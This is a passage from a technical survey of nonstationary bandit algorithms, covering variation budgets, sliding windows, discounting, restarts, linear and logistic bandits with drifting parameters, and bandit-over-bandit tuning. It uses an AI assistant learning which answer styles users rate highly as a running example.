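For three answer styles, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the construction has about 15 blocks of 669 rounds, and the better style has an advantage of 0.067. Even if the learner uses a whole block to collect 223 ratings of each style, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.047. Random variation often hides an advantage this small, and the block is over by the time the learner has reasonably good evidence.

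The theorem covers budgets between 1/K and T/K. It implies that regret grows like T^(2/3) even if V stays fixed as the horizon grows, whereas a fixed number of changes allows √T. Over a million rounds with V = 1, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and factors of K. A fixed budget is harder than a fixed number of changes because a longer horizon allows more changes, each smaller and harder to detect. With V fixed, the number of blocks grows like T^(1/3). If V grows like T^β, the regret grows like T^((2+β)/3), which becomes linear at β = 1.

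The exponent depends on what the learner observes and on the shape of the problem. In the 2013 setting of Besbes and colleagues, the minimax rate is also V^(1/3)T^(2/3) when the learner sees noisy slopes of a convex cost function, compared with √T when the function stays fixed. If the function is strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the rate falls to √(VT), compared with log T when the function stays fixed.

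### Restarting on a schedule: Rexp3

To match the lower bound, Besbes and colleagues use an algorithm with a very simple rule for forgetting. Rexp3 runs Exp3, which is EXP3.S without the term that gives every arm a share of the total weight, and resets all weights after every

τ = (K log K)^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3)

rounds. For three answer styles, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, it restarts every 691 rounds, close to the block length in the lower bound.

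The proof compares the learner with the best single arm of each block, and that arm with the oracle. Let v be the total movement of the means within a block. The best single arm can never trail the currently best arm by more than 2v. If it did in some round, the other arm would stay ahead throughout the block, because neither mean can move by more than v, and the "best single arm" would not be the best. Playing one arm for the whole block therefore costs at most 2vτ compared with the oracle. Exp3's static regret adds at most 2√(e−1) · √(τK log K). Over all blocks, the bound is

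2τV + (T/τ + 1) · 2√(e−1) · √(τK log K)

Longer blocks make the first part larger and the second smaller. The restart period above balances them and gives regret of order (K log K · V)^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the example, the two parts are about 1,380 and 1,940, which guarantees at most about 3,300 lost thumbs-up in 10,000 rounds. This guarantee is weak, but the bound based on S is vacuous here.

This argument still works if Exp3 is replaced by any other algorithm with static regret of order √T, because the best fixed arm is nearly as good as the oracle in a short block with little drift. Besbes and colleagues had already stated the general principle in 2013 that a learner that competes well with the best fixed choice can, with suitable restarts, compete with a changing one.

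Besbes and colleagues simulated two arms whose mean rewards followed opposing sine waves, with a variation budget of V = 3 and horizons from 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. In one version the means moved throughout, and in the other they used up the budget in the first third of the rounds. Averaged over 20,000 runs per setting, regret when the means moved throughout rose with a slope of 0.70 on logarithmic axes, close to the theoretical 2/3.

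Besbes and colleagues then let the budget grow as 3T^β. The measured slopes exceeded the theoretical (2+β)/3 for every β they tried, by up to 0.09. At β = 0.5, for example, the slope was 0.92 instead of 0.83. They read these results as support for the theory, and the slopes do increase with β as expected. But at β = 0.9 the budget exceeds T/2, the theorem's upper limit for two arms, at every horizon in that range. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact exponents.

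### Windows and discounting under a budget

Restarts are wasteful because the learner knows nothing at the start of each block. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that a sliding window reaches the same rate without these sudden losses of data. They build on MOSS, a variant of UCB for fixed rewards with the index

average reward of a + √(max(log(T/(K n(a))), 0) / n(a))

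where n(a) is the number of plays of arm a. The bonus falls to zero once an arm has had its equal share, T/K, of all plays. This removes the logarithm from the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB and leaves at most 49√(KT).

R-MOSS restarts MOSS every τ = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) rounds. If the means move by v within a block, arms within 2v of the best add at most 3v of regret per round, and the proof applies the analysis for fixed rewards to the other arms. Total regret is then at most 3τV, plus 49√(Kτ) for each block. The sliding-window version, SW-MOSS, uses a window of the same length and replaces T with τ in the bonus. Its window can reach back into the previous block, so the proof includes the drift in both blocks, and the first term becomes 5τV. The regret of both versions matches the lower bound up to a constant.

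D-UCB nearly matches it when 1 − γ is K^(−1/3)(T/V)^(−2/3), which corresponds to the same memory length. Its bound has an extra factor of log T because old rewards become negligible only after about log T memory lengths, and the proof includes the drift over that whole period. But D-UCB needs much less storage. With three arms, a million rounds and V = 1, SW-MOSS has to store about 14,400 past rewards, while D-UCB stores one average and one count per arm.

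The improvement of R-MOSS and SW-MOSS over Rexp3 is mostly theoretical. Their regret bounds remove a factor of (log K)^(1/3), which is 1.03 for three arms and 1.9 for a thousand, but have larger constants. With three arms and V = 1, the bound for R-MOSS exceeds the number of rounds T until T is about 420,000.

The simulations give a better reason to prefer them. Wei and Srivastava ran each algorithm 500 times on three arms, once with randomly wandering means (V = 8.09) and once with sine waves (V = 3). R-MOSS, SW-MOSS and D-UCB all had lower regret than Rexp3 and EXP3.S. Discounted Thompson sampling had the lowest regret while the best arm stayed the same, but its regret rose more at each switch and ended higher than that of R-MOSS and SW-MOSS.

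When rewards can be extreme, a single outlier can distort a short average. Wei and Srivastava therefore cap each reward at a limit that depends on the arm's number of recent plays, and they prove the same rate for restarts and windows. Discounting loses its storage advantage here because the cap rises and falls with the discounted number of plays, so the learner would have to keep every past reward to apply the current cap. Wei and Srivastava leave this as an open problem.

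A learner that does not know T can let the window grow. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (Wei and Srivastava, 2018) uses a window proportional to t^α in round t. If the number of abrupt changes S grows like T^ν, it sets α = (1−ν)/2, so the window at round T is again of order √(T/S). For drift of at most order T^(−κ) per round, it sets α = min{1, 3κ/4}. With a fixed total budget, κ = 1 and the window grows like t^(3/4), faster than the T^(2/3) window in the later paper.

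### When each measure is pessimistic

An algorithm that knows S can achieve regret of order √(KST), as EXP3.S does up to logarithmic factors regardless of the gaps between the arms' mean rewards, while one that knows the variation budget V can achieve regret of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3). The table compares the two rates over a million rounds and lists the recommended memory lengths, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of K.

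| Changes | S | V | Memory √(T/S) | Memory (T/V)^(2/3) | Regret √(ST) | Regret V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap of 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 | 8,400 |
| 100 changes of 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 2,200 | 10,000 | 21,500 |
| 10,000 changes of 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 2,200 | 100,000 | 21,500 |
| A drift of 0.000001 in every round | 999,999 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

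The regret rate based on the variation budget V, which is V^(1/3)T^(2/3) over T rounds, is looser than the rate based on the number of changes S, which is (ST)^(1/2), when there are a few large changes, and tighter when there are many small ones. The two rates are equal when S is V^(2/3)T^(1/3). For V = 10 and T = 10^6, that means about 464 changes with an average size of about 0.02.

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, prove that this crossover is real and not a product of loose bounds. They define S as one more than the maximum number of times the oracle may switch arms. When S is at most K^(−1/3)V^(2/3)T^(1/3), the best achievable regret is of order √(KST), and when S is larger, it is of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), both up to logarithmic factors. The threshold equals the number of blocks in the lower-bound construction of Besbes and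 colleagues. EXP3.S achieves both rates without restarts when its exploration rate is set from S below the threshold and from V above it.

The memory columns also differ because of their assumptions about gaps, which explain much of the disagreement between the two recommendations. The √(T/S) formula assumes large gaps, whereas the formula for V allows for gaps as small as (KV/T)^(1/3), which requires more data. If S is known, substituting it for V, which never exceeds S, protects against small gaps. The memory is then of order (T/S)^(2/3), and the regret is of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3). For 100 changes in a million rounds, this gives a memory of about 460 rounds instead of 100.

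Both measures can also overstate how much there is to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) describes a model in which a shared component moves both arms' mean rewards together, so V can keep growing while the best arm stays the same. For the assistant, this would happen if users became more generous with every answer style at once. In a separate construction, where the best arm is random again after about n rounds, the paper finds that every learner incurs regret of at least order √(K/n) per round. This bound depends on how long the best arm lasts, not on how much the means change.

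### What smooth drift allows

A variation budget allows sudden jumps, but tastes and seasonal demand often change gradually. In *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask whether gradual change makes the problem easier. They write each arm's mean reward as f(t/T), where f is defined on [0, 1]. If f may have kinks but its slope never exceeds a constant L, the budget is at most L. The minimax regret rate is still T^(2/3), so ruling out jumps does not improve it. If the slope must also change gradually, the rate falls to T^(3/5). At a million rounds, the two rates are 10,000 and about 4,000.

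The lower bound uses an arm with a constant mean of 0 and a second arm whose mean changes. In each block, the mean of the second arm either stays slightly above 0 or dips below it and returns, following a bowl-shaped curve. Let β be 1 for curves with kinks and 2 for curves whose slope changes gradually; higher values require more derivatives. A bowl that takes up a fraction d of the horizon can then have a depth of only about d^β. The block has about dT rounds, and the learner cannot reliably tell the two curves apart if dT · (d^β)² is about 1. This makes d about T^(−1/(2β+1)) and the total regret about

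d^β · T = T^((β+1)/(2β+1))

Smoother curves leave less room for harmful dips and allow a longer memory. The blocks last about T^(2/3) rounds for β = 1 (10,000 at a horizon of one million) and about T^(4/5) rounds for β = 2 (63,000 at the same horizon).

Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Budgeted Exploration, benefits from smoothness without estimating the trend. It starts each block by playing the changing arm. If that arm's total reward in the block falls below −B, the algorithm switches to the constant arm for the rest of the block, then restarts. With more than two arms, it plays them in turn and drops any whose total falls B behind the leader's.

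The learner will probably keep playing the changing arm if it is better throughout a block, and will lose about B before switching if it is worse throughout. The learner loses more when the mean crosses zero within a block, because it may drop the arm just before the arm becomes the better one. The loss then depends on how steeply the mean crosses zero.

Steep crossings are rare on a smooth curve because its slope changes gradually. If the nearest point with zero slope is ℓ blocks away, the slope at the crossing, and therefore the loss, is at most proportional to ℓ. Between two neighbouring points of zero slope, the curve only rises or only falls, so it crosses zero at most once. The loss from that crossing can therefore be averaged over roughly ℓ blocks. If d is now the block length as a fraction of the horizon, the average loss from crossings is about Ld³T per block, compared with Ld²T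 for curves with kinks. Balancing this against B, which must be about √(dT) to allow for noise, gives d = T^(−1/5) and regret of order T^(3/5), up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound, so estimating the trend could not improve the rate.

Smoothness does not help in the same way when tracking a single drifting mean. Even when the mean follows a straight line, its average over a window lags behind it by δτ/2. Smoothness helps a bandit learner because this lag matters only near a point where two arms' means cross, and two straight lines cross at most once.

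In simulations with horizons from one million to 100 million rounds, Jia and colleagues measured regret growth exponents of 0.63 for the algorithm tuned to smooth drift and 0.69 for the same algorithm tuned to drift with kinks. The smooth tuning also had the lowest regret on click data for 20 Yahoo news articles from one day in 2011, ahead of Rexp3. That test somewhat favours the smooth tuning, because the simulation drew each click from a random visit in the surrounding hour, which smooths the click rates.

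Earlier work had matching upper bounds only for β = 1 and β = 2. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) proves them for every positive β, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that does not need to know β or the size of the drift. For β = 2, it also improves the regret's growth with the number of arms from K^(4/5) to K^(2/5). Only the gaps between the arms' mean rewards have to be smooth, so the rewards of all arms may jump together without affecting the bound.

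As β grows, the rate approaches √(KT), the rate for fixed rewards. Suk notes that the upper bound also contains a factor of √(β+1), so the bound becomes useless if β grows without limit at a fixed horizon. The result therefore does not imply that every changing environment is easy, even though some smooth curve passes through any finite list of mean rewards.

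## Forgetting when rewards depend on features, 2018–2026

The algorithms described so far learn about each arm only from that arm's own rewards, so they have to play it repeatedly. An AI assistant that writes a new answer to every question, where each answer is an arm, never plays the same arm twice. Learned preference models avoid this problem by scoring an answer on its features, such as how detailed or humorous it is. A rating of one answer then helps predict the ratings of all the others.

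The linear bandit is the simplest such model. Every option has a vector x of d features, and its mean reward in round t is

⟨x, θ(t)⟩ = x₁θ₁(t) + … + x_d θ_d(t)

The learner doesn't know the parameter vector θ(t), which holds the weight that users currently give to each feature. The set of available arms can change from round to round. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which every arm has one feature of its own.

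When tastes drift, θ(t) moves, and the path length P adds up the distances:

P = Σ over t of ‖θ(t+1) − θ(t)‖

If every feature vector has length at most 1, a mean reward never changes by more than the distance θ moves, so the variation budget V is at most P. *Hedging the Drift* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of a platform that predicts clicks from the features of adverts and users. Around the release of a new iPhone, Apple's adverts become more popular even though their features stay the same.

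### Three ways to estimate moving weights

In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2019), Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu estimate the weights from a sliding window. Their estimate θ̂ minimises

λ‖θ‖² + Σ (r(s) − ⟨x(s), θ⟩)²

where the sum runs over the last τ rounds, and x(s) and r(s) are the features of the chosen option and its reward in round s. The penalty λ ensures that there is exactly one solution:

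θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ r(s) x(s), with M = λI + Σ x(s)x(s)ᵀ

The matrix M measures how much data the window contains in each direction of feature space. The learner plays the option with the highest value of

⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β√(xᵀM⁻¹x)

where β is of order √d, up to logarithms. The second term is large for options unlike those in the window. If every arm has its own feature, M is diagonal and the bonus of arm a is β/√(λ + n(a)), much like the bonus in SW-UCB.

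*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) introduces D-LinUCB, which instead multiplies each squared error by γ^(t−s). Like D-UCB, D-LinUCB doesn't have to store past observations. It needs a second matrix with squared weights, because the variance of a weighted sum depends on the squares of the weights. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces RestartUCB, which uses ordinary least squares and discards all data every H rounds. RestartUCB doesn't have to store past observations either.

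The error of all three estimates splits into the same two parts:

θ̂ − θ(t) = M⁻¹ Σ x(s)x(s)ᵀ (θ(s) − θ(t)) + M⁻¹ (Σ noise(s) x(s) − λθ(t))

The first part is bias from outdated weights. The second, which the papers call the variance part, is mainly random noise. With discounting, every sum includes the discount weights γ^(t−s). With a sliding window, the sums cover the last τ rounds, and with RestartUCB, they cover the rounds since the last restart.

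With a memory of m rounds, variance adds about d√m to the regret in each stretch of m rounds, or dT/√m in total. All three analyses originally used a seemingly obvious bound on the bias, namely the distance θ has moved within the memory. Each movement of θ then affects about m rounds, which adds mP to the regret. Russac and colleagues separately bound the effect of data older than about log T memory lengths, as in the analysis of D-UCB.

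The total of mP + dT/√m is smallest, up to a constant, at

m = (dT/P)^(2/3)

which gives regret of order d^(2/3)P^(1/3)T^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues also proved that no learner can beat this rate. Their proof adapts the block construction of Besbes and colleagues, with a new θ in each block. The upper and lower bounds matched, and P and T had the same exponents as V and T in an ordinary bandit.

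### The gap in the proof

Touati and Vincent pointed out in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that the bound on the bias was wrong. The error first appeared in the analysis of the sliding window, and later work on discounting, restarts and randomised exploration repeated it.

To bound the bias, the proofs break the difference θ(s) − θ(t) into single steps. The step from θ(p) to θ(p+1) enters the bias multiplied by the matrix M⁻¹A, where A is the sum of x(s)x(s)ᵀ over the rounds in memory up to round p. The original bound holds if this matrix never lengthens a vector. Its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, because A is only a part of M, and this would be enough if M⁻¹A were symmetric. But M⁻¹A is a product of two symmetric matrices, which need not be symmetric, and a non-symmetric matrix can stretch vectors by far more than its largest eigenvalue.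 Zhao and colleagues give the example of the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1). Both its eigenvalues are 1, yet it maps (0, 1) to (−10, 1), which is about ten times as long.

This can happen with real least-squares data. Zhao and colleagues construct a case with two features and λ = 1. Here the features are called humour and detail, and the memory is 3,000 rounds. The learner first gives 1,000 answers with a humour score of 0.032 and a detail score of 0.9995, then 2,000 answers with scores of 0.022 and 0.9997. After the first 1,000 rounds, the users' weight on detail falls by 0.1 and their weight on humour stays the same. Even without noise, the estimated weight on humour is then too high by 0.58, nearly six times the total movement of θ. The rewards fell just as the answers became slightly less humorous, so least squares attributes much of the fall to humour.

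With this error, predictions are off by only about 0.03 for answers like those in the data, but by 0.58 for a purely humorous answer. If such an answer becomes available, the learner may greatly overrate it.

The stretching factor grows with the memory. In this construction, it is 5.9 for a memory of 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000 rounds. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is always at least 0.056√H, so no constant can replace the 1 in the original argument.

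They also prove that the factor is at most of order √(dH), which is enough for a weaker regret bound:

√d · H^(3/2) P + dT/√H

The best restart period is now about d^(1/4)√(T/P), and the regret bound is of order d^(7/8)P^(1/4)T^(3/4). The same correction applies to the sliding-window and discounted algorithms, which themselves stay the same. At a million rounds with P = 1, the regret bound rises from 10,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors of d.

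*Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (Faury, Russac and colleagues, 2021) shows that the old rate still holds when each option lies along one of d perpendicular axes. M and A are then diagonal, so their product is symmetric and the original bias bound is correct. This case covers more than ordinary bandits, because the options can change and there can be infinitely many of them. But the condition is unrealistic for most models of preference, since an answer could be humorous or detailed to any degree but never both.

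### Treating drift as model error

Another exception is when the set of options never changes. A learner that knows P can then reach the T^(2/3) rate by restarting an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards. The argument resembles the one for Rexp3, which compares the algorithm with the best single arm in each block. This argument fails when the options change, because the best option can be different in every round even while θ is constant.

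Hu, Yao and colleagues restored the rate for changing options in July 2026 with *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*. They divide the horizon into blocks and treat θ as fixed at its value from the start of each block. If θ moves by a total of p within a block and feature vectors have length at most 1, this fixed model predicts every mean reward to within p. Drift is then a special case of misspecification, the problem of learning with a model that is slightly wrong.

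Some algorithms for misspecified models have regret of order √n + nε over n rounds, where ε is the largest prediction error of the best fixed model, even if they don't know ε. With ε = p and blocks of m rounds, the total over all blocks is

T/√m + mP

up to factors of d and logarithms. This has the same form as the original bound, so the best block length is again about (T/P)^(2/3) and the regret is of order P^(1/3)T^(2/3).

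Hu and colleagues use SquareCB.Lin+, an algorithm that chooses options at random, favouring those with high predicted rewards while covering many directions of feature space. Its regret depends on the prediction errors for options it is likely to play, so the argument doesn't require an accurate estimate of θ. In the example above, the prediction errors were small even though the estimated weight on humour was badly wrong.

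SquareCB.Lin+ needs a guess for ε, so Hu and colleagues run several copies, each with double the previous guess. A second algorithm, CORRAL, chooses among the copies and does nearly as well as the best of them. For a block of 10,000 rounds, about 15 copies are enough if θ and the feature vectors have length at most 1.

If each round has K options, restarting a single algorithm, SupLinUCB, also achieves the rate, with extra factors of log K. SupLinUCB is a relative of LinUCB, the standard upper-confidence method for linear bandits, and sorts its observations into separate data sets by how uncertain the chosen option was. Its guarantee requires the options not to depend on the learner's earlier choices. The CORRAL version allows such dependence, which is common in advertising, where a user who has seen an advert too often may no longer be eligible for it. Both guarantees require θ to change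 independently of the learner's choices.

These results don't improve the guarantees for the windowed, discounted and restarted versions of LinUCB, whose proved rate remains P^(1/4)T^(3/4) for general options. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample concerns one step of the proof, so it doesn't establish that the algorithms are that slow. They wrote that they were not sure whether the analysis or the algorithm was responsible. Hu and colleagues assume that P is known, and they leave open whether one algorithm could replace CORRAL and its copies. Their general bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d^(1/6), which is about 2.2 for 100 features.

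### Yes-or-no feedback

A linear model can predict approval rates below 0 or above 1. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the logistic bandit keeps predictions between 0 and 1 by passing ⟨x, θ(t)⟩ through the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. If x is the difference between the features of two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. The logistic bandit is a generalised linear bandit, in which the mean reward is an increasing function of ⟨x, θ(t)⟩.

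The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 0 and 1, where the feedback gives little information about θ. The slope is 0.25 at ⟨x, θ⟩ = 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Regret bounds worsen as the smallest possible slope, c, shrinks, and 1/c grows exponentially with the norm of θ.

The bounds assume that the estimate stays within the known limits on θ, because the slope can be much smaller outside them. When θ is fixed, the learner can project an estimate that falls outside back into the permitted region, but drift complicates this. Faury and colleagues found that earlier extensions to drift had assumed that the estimate stays within the limits, but in their own simulations it often did not. Their algorithm uses discounting and a more complicated projection, because their analysis measures the bias and the noise in different ways. For general options, its regret is of order P^(1/5)T^(4/5),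 which is about 63,000 at a million rounds with P = 1.

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, showed that much of this complexity came from the proof. They multiply the features and noise in each past round by the square root of that round's weight, which gives the problem the same form as an unweighted one. Since no weight exceeds 1, this doesn't increase the noise, so standard noise bounds apply, and the matrix M is enough to measure both parts of the error.

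For linear rewards, D-LinUCB's second matrix becomes unnecessary. In the simulations of Zhao and colleagues, D-LinUCB had taken nearly twice as long to run as the other methods because it maintained both matrices. Wang and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(P/(dT))

and obtain regret of order d^(3/4)P^(1/4)T^(3/4). The better dependence on d comes from this choice of γ, so D-LinUCB can benefit from it too.

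The gains are larger for logistic-type models. The simple projection works again, and the rate improves from P^(1/5)T^(4/5) to P^(1/4)T^(3/4), the same as for linear rewards. The dependence on c falls from 1/c to c^(−3/4) for generalised linear bandits and to c^(−1/2) for a class that includes the logistic bandit. If ⟨x, θ⟩ ranges from −3 to 3, the three factors are about 22, 10 and 4.7.

The remaining problem was computation. With linear rewards, the learner can compute its estimate from a few running sums. Logistic models have no such sums, so the learner has to refit the model to all its past observations in every round. The projection is also a non-convex problem, with no guarantee that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

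Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, replace this fit with one small update per round. They approximate the loss on the newest observation by a quadratic function around the current estimate. The new estimate minimises this function plus a penalty for moving away from the current one. The penalty is large in directions where recent data are informative, and discounting gradually reduces the effect of older data on it. The learner stores only the estimate and one d × d matrix, so memory and computation per round don't grow with time. The regret bound is of order c^(−1/2)d^(3/4)P^(1/4)T^(3/4), as good as the one Wang and colleagues prove for logistic models.

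Lee and Oh tested the method on simulated yes-or-no feedback over 5,000 rounds, with five features and 30 new options in each round. In one setting θ moved once around a circle, and in the other it changed sign halfway through. Their method had the lowest regret in both settings, for circles of radius 1 and 3 and for vectors of length 1 and 3. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because several competitors depend on the non-convex projection, which the simulation could only approximate. Lee and Oh also divided the confidence bonuses of all methods by five, since the theoretical values lead to too much exploration in practice.

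One competitor, MASTER, detects changes and has a T^(2/3) regret guarantee that does not require P as an input. Its regret grew almost linearly, but the guarantee covers only fixed sets of options. Hu and colleagues' result allows changing options, but only for linear rewards. For yes-or-no feedback with changing options, P^(1/4)T^(3/4) is the best rate with a valid proof among the methods that Lee and Oh compare.

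### What the wrong rate meant for memory length

The original and repaired bounds imply very different memory lengths. The table gives their values for a million rounds with P = 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors of d.

| Bias and variance terms for memory m | Recommended memory | Bound at m = 1,000 | Bound at m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: mP + T/√m | 10,000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
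| Repaired: m^(3/2)P + T/√m | 1,000 | 63,000 | 1,010,000 |

Tuning LinUCB with the original formula gives a memory ten times as long as the repaired analysis supports. That memory also leaves the learner without any useful guarantee, because m^(3/2)P equals T at m = (T/P)^(2/3) for any T and P. If the original bound were correct, using the shorter memory of 1,000 rounds would do much less harm, raising that bound from 20,000 to 33,000.

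The logistic bandit had the opposite problem, a memory that was too short. The discount factor used by Faury and colleagues gives a memory of about 250 rounds in this example, and a better analysis by Wang and colleagues increased it to 1,000 rounds.

The repaired formula may still give too short a memory in practice. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, θ moved halfway round a circle over 50,000 rounds. With two features, the repaired formula gives a memory of 150 rounds and the original one about 1,000. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the repaired value by ten and used 1,500 rounds for all three methods. Discounting had the lowest regret, followed by the window and restarts. When θ jumped instead, the window and restarts did better than discounting. None of the simulations used the shorter memory, so they don't show which formula works better.

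Over a million rounds with P = 1, the algorithms of Hu and colleagues should restart about every 10,000 rounds, whereas the guarantee for RestartUCB is based on restarting every 1,000. The memory length with the best proven guarantee therefore depends on how the learner estimates and explores, as well as on how fast preferences drift.

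## Learning the window length, and the limits of the best fixed window, 2018–2026

The memory lengths recommended so far depend on how much the rewards will change, which a learner rarely knows in advance. One option is to choose a window as if V were 1. For K arms, Cheung and colleagues show that SW-UCB with a window of τ rounds has regret of order

τV + T√(K/τ)

up to logarithms. The blind choice τ = K^(1/3)T^(2/3) turns this into K^(1/3)T^(2/3)(V + 1). The exponent of T is still the best possible for a fixed V, but the regret now grows in proportion to V instead of V^(1/3). Once V reaches T^(1/3), the bound exceeds T and guarantees nothing. Over a million rounds this happens at V = 100, which is an average drift of only 0.0001 per round.

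A shorter blind window raises this limit but loosens the bound when little changes. With τ = √T, and ignoring factors of K, the bound is V√T + T^(3/4). At a million rounds, it remains useful until V is close to 1,000, but it is about 32,000 even if nothing changes.

Estimating V from early data does not solve the problem either. Cheung and colleagues let the rewards drift without any pattern, so rewards that barely change in the first half may still change a lot in the second.

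### A bandit that chooses windows

Cheung and colleagues instead treat the candidate windows as the arms of a second bandit. They call the method bandit-over-bandit. It works as follows, with figures for three answer styles and a million rounds:

1. Divide the horizon into blocks of H = √(KT) rounds. This gives 578 blocks of up to 1,732 rounds.
2. List candidate windows between 1 and H, each larger than the last by roughly the same factor. Here there are nine: 1, 2, 6, 16, 41, 105, 268, 681 and 1,732.
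3. At the start of each block, draw a window from the list, discard all earlier ratings and run a fresh copy of SW-UCB with that window until the block ends.
4. Add up the rewards from the block, rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1, and use it to update the weight of that window with Exp3, the algorithm that Rexp3 restarts.

With the prescribed exploration rate of 0.14, Exp3 picks a window uniformly at random in about 80 of the 578 blocks, so each window gets about nine of these trials. Exp3 suits this task because the most useful window may change unpredictably from block to block, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. That guarantee is relative to the best single window over the whole horizon, so it does not ensure that Exp3 will use a long window in quiet periods and a short one in turbulent periods.

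The list can be short because the regret is not very sensitive to the window. Neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of about 2.5 here, and never by much more than e. If the ideal window lies between two candidates, the shorter one increases the noise term T√(K/τ) by a factor of at most about 1.6 and reduces the drift term τV. Offering every window from 1 to H would make the choice much harder, because Exp3 would have 1,732 options and only 578 blocks in which to try them.

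The proof requires the fresh start in step 3. If the learner kept its data when switching from a window of 41 rounds to one of 681, the longer window would contain plays chosen using the shorter one. Its reward would then not show how well a window of 681 rounds does when the learner uses it throughout. Discarding the data ensures that an option's reward in one block does not depend on the options chosen in earlier blocks, as Exp3's guarantee requires.

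### The price of choosing

Exp3 makes T/H choices, each worth up to H in reward. With N candidate windows, its regret against the best one is of order

H · √(N · T/H) = √(NTH)

N grows only like log T, so this extra regret is about √(TH). Shorter blocks reduce it because they give Exp3 more trials, each affecting fewer rounds.

But the fresh starts also mean that no window can effectively be longer than H. If V is small, the ideal window of K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) rounds does not fit into a block. The best the learner can do is to use all the data in the block, at a cost of about T√(K/H). This cost falls as the blocks get longer. Setting it equal to √(TH) gives H = √(KT), and both costs are then K^(1/4)T^(3/4). The full bound is of order

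(KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) + K^(1/4)T^(3/4)

The first part of the bound is the regret with a known budget, and the second is the extra regret from not knowing the budget. The original conference paper by Cheung and colleagues had a weaker bound, of order (V + 1)^(1/4)T^(3/4) ignoring factors of K. The extended version improves it by analysing the case where the ideal window fits into a block separately from the case where it does not.

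The table compares the bounds at a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and factors of K.

| V | Window tuned to V | Blind window, T^(2/3) | Bandit-over-bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 21,500 | 100,000 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 46,000 | 1,000,000 | 78,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | no guarantee | 132,000 |

The blind window has a better bound than bandit-over-bandit only while V is below about 5. The extra term in the bandit-over-bandit bound is its largest term until V reaches about T^(1/4), which is 32 here.

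The bound's constants matter at a horizon of a million rounds. With nine windows and 578 blocks, the usual Exp3 guarantee allows a loss of about 485,000 thumbs-up from the choice of window alone. This figure assumes that one window could earn everything in a block while another earns nothing. Real windows differ much less, so the theorem is better evidence for how regret grows than for how large it is.

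For linear bandits, not knowing the path length P doesn't worsen the proven regret rate when P is at least about 1. Zhao and colleagues use bandit-over-bandit to choose RestartUCB's restart period from a list of periods, each twice the previous one. This adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret bound, but the repaired bound for a known P is already of order P^(1/4)T^(3/4). The ideal period of about √(T/P) also fits into a block. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) applies the same scheme to reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations as well as rewards. It uses a variant of Exp3 to choose the learning algorithm's settings from about log T candidates.

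An algorithm that doesn't know V must sometimes do worse than one tuned to it, even when rewards contain no noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers a learner that sees an arm's exact mean reward whenever it plays that arm. If the learner knows that nothing will change, it can play every arm once and keep the best, for a regret of at most K. If it knows only that V is at most 1, the best possible regret is of order K + √(KT), because it has to keep checking whether another arm has improved. A learner that doesn't know which case it faces must either make checks it may not need or risk missing an improvement. Zhang proves that any single algorithm must, in some case, have a regret larger than the best tuned algorithm's by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4). For three arms and a million rounds, this factor is about 24, ignoring constants.

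The comparison is less harsh with noisy rewards, because worst-case regret is then of order √(KT) even if nothing changes. Checks that add about this much regret are enough to find an improvement while keeping regret at a similar level. Later algorithms that restart when they detect a change reach the rate (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for K arms without needing V as an input, so the T^(3/4) term comes from bandit-over-bandit and not from the problem.

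### Simulations and loan data

Cheung and colleagues first tested two arms whose mean rewards followed opposing sine waves between 0.2 and 0.8, over 30,000 to 240,000 rounds. With a known budget parameter of V = 1, SW-UCB had about 20% of the regret of EXP3.S. When V was T^(1/3) and unknown to the learner, bandit-over-bandit had much lower regret than SW-UCB with a window set without using V.

The second comparison strongly favours bandit-over-bandit. Each wave lasts about 0.4T^(2/3) rounds. For two arms, the blind formula gives a window of 1.26T^(2/3) rounds, which covers about three full waves at every horizon. Both arms have the same average reward over a full wave.

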